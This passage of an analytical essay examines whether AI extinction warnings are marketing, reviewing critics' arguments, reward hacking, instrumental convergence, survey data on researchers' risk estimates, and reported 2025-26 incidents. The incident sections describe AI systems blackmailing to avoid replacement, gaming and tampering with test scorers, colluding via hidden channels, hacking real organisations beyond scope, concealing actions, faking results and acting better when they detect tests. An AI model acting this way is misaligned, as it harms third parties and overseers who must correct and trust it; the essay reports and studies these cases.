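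The danger was real, but the warning was also excellent publicity for the model's power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, which describes its tests of the model, reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores as well as the dangers. A model has to understand code extremely well to find a flaw that programmers have missed for twenty years, so anyone who needs a programmer will take the warning as a recommendation.

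Customers and officials most need alarming findings when a new model comes out, though critics find that timing suspicious. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Companies do choose how dramatically to present their findings. For example, no law required Anthropic to announce Mythos with what the Straits Times columnist calls a "slick video".

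### Whether the advertising works

Buyers can learn something about what a model can currently do from warnings about hacking, but not from warnings of extinction. The Straits Times columnist cites research going back to the 1940s that found people trust a speaker more if he admits a weakness in his case. A car dealer may well gain trust by admitting that a car uses a lot of petrol, but would probably sell fewer cars by warning that it might kill many people.

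There is little evidence that talk of extinction attracts investors. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading. They found no evidence that the talk caused the growth, and think the success of ChatGPT explains both. Anthropic's sales are not strong evidence for the critics either, because its revenue had already climbed to about $30 billion a year by the week it announced Mythos, so customers had come for models they could already use.

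The companies' paid advertising is better evidence of whether they use fear to sell their products. Fast Company describes Super Bowl commercials with the slogan "You can just build things" and a promotional email suggesting that ChatGPT could draft "a kind text" to reschedule a meeting. If marketing departments thought warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably include them. The article argues that the gloom is damaging the industry's brand, and cites a March 2026 poll in which 57 per cent of Americans said AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

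Investors are a more plausible audience than customers, since people who buy shares in a risky company may care more about enormous returns than about a pleasant brand. But investors would hear about the dangers anyway. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in their prospectuses before selling shares. A company that hides a known risk from its shareholders could be sued.

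### What insiders believe and what they may say

Several heads of AI companies voiced these fears before they had companies to promote, which makes pretence unlikely. Their staff seem to share the fears. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually own more shares, so a cynic could attribute their concern to financial interest. That makes it harder to explain why Evan Hubinger, in his post backing Coxon, admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The marketing theory explains little if it fits a blunder equally well.

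Insiders had also been saying such things for years without causing a panic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's posts with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Coxon's posts got more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. If he is right, the panic of September was due more to luck and timing than to anyone's skill at frightening people.

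Some companies have tried to keep their employees quiet. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to TIME.

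In October 2026 Palisade Research published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk. The blogger thezvi says that such interviews mostly feature former employees because companies discourage current employees from discussing the risk. He blames cultural pressure more than formal bans, and thinks Anthropic is especially restrictive. He concludes that the warnings can't be marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would not silence the employees best able to spread it.

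His argument weakens the idea that any alarm is good for business. A company might still follow a subtler strategy, letting its chief executive describe the danger alongside a reassuring plan but not wanting a junior researcher to say that no plan exists. Most companies control what their staff tell the press, whatever the subject. Hubinger and Marks both spoke publicly while working for Anthropic, so the pressure there had limits.

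Anonymous warnings are better evidence of sincerity. On 28 July 2026, the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories won no fame by signing. They may have had various reasons for hiding their names, but they evidently didn't expect their employers to reward them for helping with publicity.

### The critics' own use of fear

Opponents of AI regulation also use fear. The threat they cite most often is China, and Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies that whoever comes second loses everything. The Dossier warns of "complete tyranny" if governments adopt MIRI's proposed treaty. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers", which invites people to fear the safety advocates.

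Ng also tells a frightening story with a political purpose. He says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power for years, and that the resulting shortage of nuclear plants led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He worries that overblown fears of AI could deprive people of its benefits in the same way. His account leaves out Chernobyl, which made people afraid of nuclear power independently of the oil companies. Still, he isn't fearmongering, because he presumably believes what he says.

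The same applies to fear of China. A politician who sincerely expects China to dominate the world with AI should say so, and listeners should ask for evidence. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026, one senator argued that a state as controlling as China's would never let AI agents run wild and would stop when it met the same problems, so "we're not really in a race". Another said that China doesn't care about human life. Both remarks come from an observer's account, reproduced by thezvi, that doesn't name the senators.

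### The distraction argument

Some critics care less about whether the fear is sincere than about its effect. Their distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, and that this suits the industry.

*Nature* made this accusation in a June 2023 editorial that the AI Now Institute quotes at length. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to compete to build one, which brought investment to technology companies and weakened the case for regulating them. It also complained that this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its closing claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

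Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, applies the argument to a report commissioned by the US government. The report recommended making it illegal to train AI models above a certain size, and considering jail for people who published the parameters of powerful models. Bender objects that it treated the models as the danger and ignored what companies were doing with them, including stealing creative work, exploiting the workers who clean up models' output, polluting, and using algorithms to avoid responsibility for decisions. She says all of that would continue as "business as usual" under the proposals. These harms are a good reason to want other laws as well. But a ban on training larger models would have hurt the leading companies badly, so it is a poor example of fear serving the industry.

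Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies found a new trick, pointing at a huge future danger so that present ones look small. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning of extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. He says she later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

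This sequence doesn't show that the first event caused the last. When OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act in 2022, it argued that its model was not high-risk, which is much closer to the old tobacco method. The final act also added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, partly because of fears about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril's theory also contradicts Sacks's, because Kayser-Bril thinks the companies use fear to escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they use it to get more.

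Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the debate about policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from the harms of today.

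They doubt every part of this argument. Even if talk of extinction did bring in investment, they argue, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they are prominent in most industries because they have money and power, and they usually play risks down. Calls for self-regulation can distract people, but companies make them whether or not anyone is discussing extinction.

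Research has found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion from AI's present harms towards its future risks. In February 2024, for example, Google's Sundar Pichai called his company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable". Steering discussion towards future risks would also be a risky tactic, since frightened politicians might regulate more. Politicians have continued to act on present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

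Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Search data and charitable funding suggest that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had already argued that people should discuss both. Participants in a University of Zurich experiment stayed alert to present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Swoboda and colleagues concede that priorities sometimes conflict. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might help with discrimination but do nothing about extinction.

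This is a convincing reply to the claim that politicians forgot about present harms in 2023 and 2024. It is less convincing about who gets heard. Swoboda and colleagues explain why executives dominate the debate, but Nature's editors could accept the explanation and still object that other people are left out. A law can also displace other laws even if public attention to present harms doesn't shrink. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which concentrated on catastrophic dangers, would have overridden some state laws. If those had included laws against everyday harms, the people they protect would have lost that protection.

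Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability. She told The Washington Post, in its report on the video creators, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that large sums going to the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or to fight, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her version of the argument doesn't depend on scheming by the industry, because this could happen even if everyone on both sides were sincere.

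## The technical case behind the warnings

AI safety advocates have a reply to the charge of fearmongering that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. They say their warnings follow from an argument that outsiders can check for themselves:

1. Developers can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it to score well on something they can measure.
2. A capable system can find ways to score well that its developers did not want.
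3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access to other systems, and harder to achieve once somebody has switched the system off.
4. More capable systems are better at all of this, so people may one day be unable to stop one that is pursuing the wrong aim.

### Rewards that miss the point

The gap between a score and what its designers want is an old engineering problem. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) described a program that learned to steer a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage.

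An example with invented numbers shows why circling earned more points than riding to the target. Suppose the target is 1,000 metres away and the program earns one point for every metre it gets closer, but loses none for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer during half of each lap and moves 40 metres back during the other half, so each lap earns about 40 points. After about 25 laps the program has matched the straight ride, and it can keep circling. If the designers also deducted a point for every metre in the wrong direction, a lap would earn nothing.

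A reader discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), an essay attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book, used the bicycle to argue that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting such failures. Researchers had noticed them before the institute existed. That seems right, but it also helps the advocates, because it means the first half of their argument came from people who built learning systems rather than from campaigners.

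Developers of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They reward models for passing tests or giving answers that people approve of, but a program can pass a test without working properly, and people often approve of flattery. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will escape human control, yet in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026) he blames this kind of training for cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. A fault in thousands of lines of code may also be harder to spot than a circling bicycle.

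### Why many aims favour power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent systems are likely to seek certain things because those things help with a wide range of aims, an idea called the instrumental convergence thesis. A program that runs a warehouse, for example, has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't ship orders while it is off.

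Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their work before criticising it. They defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average covers all the rewards the agent might be pursuing. So an agent has power in this sense when it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have.

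They then proved that situations with more options tend to give more power. Shutdown is the extreme case because it leaves no options. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of five states, including shutdown, and rewards were assigned to the states at random. Shutdown would be the best outcome only one time in five.

Thorstad objects that nobody assigns an AI system's values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, and has only one obvious way to help her across, but the number of bad options doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. If so, developers have an easy way to make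 AI safe. But if an intelligent agent would have no such tendency, because it would see that the states are all much the same, then counting states reveals little about shutdown either.

This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still supports a more modest claim, that an agent doesn't need an unusual or malicious aim to have a reason to avoid shutdown. Mathematics alone can't settle whether trained systems act on such reasons.

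### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated office, where emails hinted that a newer model might soon replace it. Claude threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the scenario specified that its replacement would have similar values.

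A larger study that year placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model could read the company's email, and learned either that it faced replacement or that its instructions conflicted with what the company now wanted. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The researchers had deliberately left the models few alternatives, so these figures are almost no guide to how often a model would blackmail an ordinary user.

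The experiments also can't show that the models have anything like a will to live. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including thrillers, so they may be following a familiar plot in which a threatened employee discovers a secret and uses it as blackmail. But a model that followed the same plot with access to a real company's email would still be blackmailing someone.

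In May 2026 Anthropic said that it had changed its training and that several later models never resorted to blackmail in the original test. It added that the models might have learned about the test beforehand and that good results there didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. A follow-up study that summer partly supported this caution. In one simulation Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. Once, it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work, although it had never applied the treatment being tested. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to expose faults and warned that 20 runs per model were too few to rank the models by safety.

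### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack arose from a test of hacking ability, not an experiment designed to produce misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Greenblatt (2026), one of three outsiders who investigated, reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

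About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of the cheating. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI to help detect the intrusion. The agents got into a limited set of internal data and obtained some credentials for the company's services.

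The incident closely follows the first steps of the advocates' argument. OpenAI used a score to measure hacking ability, and the agents pursued the score. Getting into another company's computers then became useful for an aim that had nothing to do with that company. The agents also had information that the bicycle program lacked. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

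Still, the agents were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had asked for this kind of behaviour, though Hugging Face was not a permitted target. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board. The attackers apparently hacked Hugging Face to get a better score, not to gain independence from OpenAI or lasting control of anything.

Outsiders know this much because OpenAI gave them access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Six days is a short time to explain the behaviour of so many agents, but the basic facts don't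 depend on OpenAI's account, since Hugging Face has its own records.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The suggestion that it might be the last is speculation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers reached a more modest conclusion, that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

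### The British test

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its practice at the time, and had turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's generally available models carry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations.

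In one run Mythos 5 failed at the exercise and turned to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic later replayed the run from a point well into the task. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Because the replays started partway through, the 83 per cent is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack somebody in a fresh test.

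The model's reasoning often treated real targets as part of the simulation. To test whether this explained the attacks, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This didn't reduce the attacks. The model often went ahead even after acknowledging, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly due to models behaving better when they detect a test.

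### How common such incidents are

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Its 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports four cases, not counting the British one, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

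The search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, but that ratio isn't a failure rate. The first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, so in most of the rest the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic then used Claude to review those 9.2 million, so one of its models was checking the conduct of others. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases.

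Anthropic also changed its explanation. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that letter, according to thezvi. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, but also two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter counts against the view that Anthropic exaggerates every danger, because it played one down.

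METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outsiders to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Not all of these incidents involved hacking. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to produce examples of using web pages, had found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which the police system classified as spam.

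### Why METR judged the current risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of its own models causing a catastrophe. It rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. One reason was an experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

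METR's first review of the report came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or could reliably contain them. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

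METR describes its review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several of the weaknesses among its own limitations: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, might change suddenly as they grow, and might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

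METR's finding partly supports both sides. It contradicts the claim that the models of summer 2026 were about to destroy humanity. But a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it gets stronger, so the finding will not hold indefinitely. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the risk of catastrophe low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR also found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models could not yet make the most important contributions to that work on their own.

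### Whether the argument can be tested

Two of Andreessen's complaints concern the argument itself. He says that the warnings can't be tested, and that AI can't have goals because it isn't alive. The second complaint disputes the idea that AI systems would seek power, and the incidents are evidence against much of that complaint. OpenAI's agents pursued a score for days and overcame obstacles on the way, and their effect on Hugging Face didn't depend on whether they were alive.

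His complaint about testing is better. Nobody can safely test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or the claim that it wouldn't. But the earlier steps of the argument lead to testable predictions. If models kept getting more capable and the misbehaviour disappeared even in situations developers had never trained for, the argument would look much weaker. The record up to December 2026 is mixed, because developers have mostly fixed the blackmail they knew about but then found other kinds of misbehaviour.

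Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the company Mechanize, make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in more detail. They have a stake in the answer because critics say their company's work will destroy the world. They write that the book relies on parables and presents almost no experimental evidence that current training methods produce alien motives. They argue that the examples it does offer, such as blackmail and flattery, are things people do, and that if models have picked up human drives from human writing, a very intelligent model might be no worse than a very intelligent person.

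One reader replied that this is little comfort, because a single selfish human with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous. The essay's point about alien motives works against Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, but the general version requires only that an AI's aims conflict with people's.

The essay also disputes the claim that a system can learn something other than what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They think this makes training more like bringing up a child. A child raised among people who all think lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

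The difference is real, but another reader pointed out that developers adjust all those connections according to a fairly simple scoring rule. Developers can change every part of a network without knowing which changes would make it honest. OpenAI, for example, presumably never meant to train agents that would attack Hugging Face.

The critics' best argument concerns the final step, from capable systems to systems that nobody can stop. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will get only one try, because every safety method has to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors reply that there is a lot of room between a harmless program and an all-powerful one. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say that as AI systems pass through this middle range, people will see them fail and correct them, as they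 did with cars and aeroplanes.

The summer of 2026 fits this picture quite well. Agents did something alarming, Hugging Face caught them, outsiders investigated, and companies tightened their tests. But correcting failures depends on noticing them and having time to respond. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are about whether failures would be noticed, and faster development leaves less time to respond. People who accept that current models misbehave seem to disagree mainly about whether these conditions will hold. Those who expect to notice every serious failure while it is still small have much less reason to fear one that cannot be corrected.

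### Whether a model that understands morality is safe

Thorstad thinks the old examples of reward hacking are poor evidence about advanced systems because they involve such simple programs. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was asked to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and got a refusal stating that the model's aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. He argues that a system that understands instructions this well is unlikely to interpret them so disastrously.

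Mythos 5's behavior is a good reason to doubt that inference. The model could also explain why its attack would be harmful, but it continued the attack anyway. A model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

Thorstad's stronger objection is about degree. Money would help most people with most of their aims, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An advocate who predicts catastrophe because power is useful has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument for that in the literature he examines.

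None of the incidents fills this gap. An agent that cheats on a test and breaks into a company has shown poor scruples, but many people who cheat in exams would never commit murder. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* noted that current models don't generally try to influence the world beyond their task, for example by quietly steering money towards causes they like. The commenter also said that models don't strategically cover up their mistakes, which is harder to believe after Gemini's 11 concealed actions.

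An advocate can answer that the danger doesn't require most AI systems to be ruthless, because if companies run millions of agents, a few very capable ones with bad aims might be enough. That is a fair reply to the demand for a general law about intelligent agents, but it leaves open whether the other systems and the people using them could stop those few.

### From misbehaviour to extinction

The researcher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe into six claims, which makes it easier to see where the incidents matter. He estimates how likely each claim is if the ones before it are true, and multiplies the estimates. The probabilities below are invented to represent someone who was unsure about misalignment before the summer of 2026 and took the incidents seriously.

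| Claim | Before the incidents | After |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build powerful AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look useful | 50% | 80% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 20% | 20% |
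| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 90% |
| **All six** | **about 4%** | **about 9%** |

The incidents more than double this person's estimate. But the result depends heavily on the 20 per cent given to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, and the incidents provide little evidence about that. Someone who put that claim at 2 per cent would end up below 1 per cent overall, even after accepting everything METR and the British institute reported. None of the agents took lasting control of anything, and people stopped or repelled them with ordinary tools. Humanity could also lose control without going extinct, so a forecast that AI will kill everyone depends on the further claim that losing control would lead to extinction.

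Acemoglu accepts that training on bad measures produces cheating, but he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". He recommends building AI for narrow uses with carefully chosen measures. His condition matters because many safety researchers would say that nobody yet knows how to train and monitor very capable models well enough. His recommendation would also slow the race to general AI, so he and the advocates he disagrees with want some of the same things.

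Thorstad argues that policymakers' unprecedented concern about extinction should have an equally strong argument behind it. This is a reasonable demand for MIRI's treaty, which is based on what a future system might do. It applies much less to a law that makes companies report serious incidents, because those incidents have already begun.

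## What AI researchers outside the companies believe

If advocates warned of catastrophe only to gain influence, AI researchers with nothing to gain from the warnings should be much less worried. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey, which he dates to 2024, of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something comparable. The detailed results of the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts are slightly less alarming.

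### The 2023 survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first and most common was how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The third was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years. Everyone also estimated how likely it was that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long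 run.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

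Respondents in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5 per cent. This goes against the critics' prediction that academics would be less worried. But "industry" includes any firm that employs AI researchers, not just the few that build frontier AI, and equal medians can hide differences because people tend to give round numbers. Seniority also seems to have made little difference. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' citation counts and the years they started their doctorates had only minimal effects on how well they expected AI to turn out.

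The researchers gave similar estimates before the companies' warnings of 2023, so they were not simply repeating those warnings. The median answer to the most common question was also 5 per cent in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent in 2016, before Anthropic was founded.

The stability of the extinction estimate is also a reason not to take the exact figure too seriously. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years earlier, but their mean estimate of the risk of extinction rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. Someone who had worked out the risk carefully would probably have revised it after changing their forecast so much.

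The survey gives much less support to the advocates' proposals than to their worries. Although 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower and 38 per cent chose faster. They also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The advocates' argument depends heavily on AI systems taking actions to gain power, which was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

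These opinions predate the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. Alexander guesses that current numbers would be higher. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the extinction question to 241 AI models, still compared their answers with those the researchers gave in 2023.

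### What academics could gain from concern

University researchers can have a personal stake in the debate even if no AI company employs them. Funders such as Open Philanthropy pay for work on AI safety, journalists quote professors who sound alarmed, and anyone who says in a survey that society should prioritise safety research may hope to receive some of the funding.

Few of the survey's respondents can have built careers on warning about AI, since only about 10 per cent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Most AI researchers probably profit more from enthusiasm about AI than from fear of it, because fear could bring restrictions on their work. The survey was also anonymous, so respondents couldn't win grants or publicity by exaggerating. Lying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, but self-interest could still have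 shaped what respondents sincerely believed.

### Who chose to answer

The 85 per cent who didn't reply are a bigger problem. Of those who did, 58 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. If fewer than about 49 per cent of the non-respondents would have said the same, which is quite possible, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5 per cent. But even if only a quarter of them would have, that view would still be held by 30 per cent of all the researchers invited.

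Grace and colleagues tried to attract researchers who weren't worried about AI as well as those who were, so their invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. They then looked up details of 589 people who hadn't replied. People in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely, so the results represent junior academics better than senior people in companies.

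*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much selection can affect survey results. Before a Harvard event about AI risk, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question, three times the researchers' mean.

Critics also distrust the survey's funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts' effective altruist supporters of influencing how it framed the questions about extinction. Open Philanthropy recommended a $345,000 grant for the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. A critic might answer that it is easy to fund because several funders share the same fear. Grace has better evidence from respondents who had thought little or very little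 about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm and their median was also 5 per cent.

### How the question changes the answer

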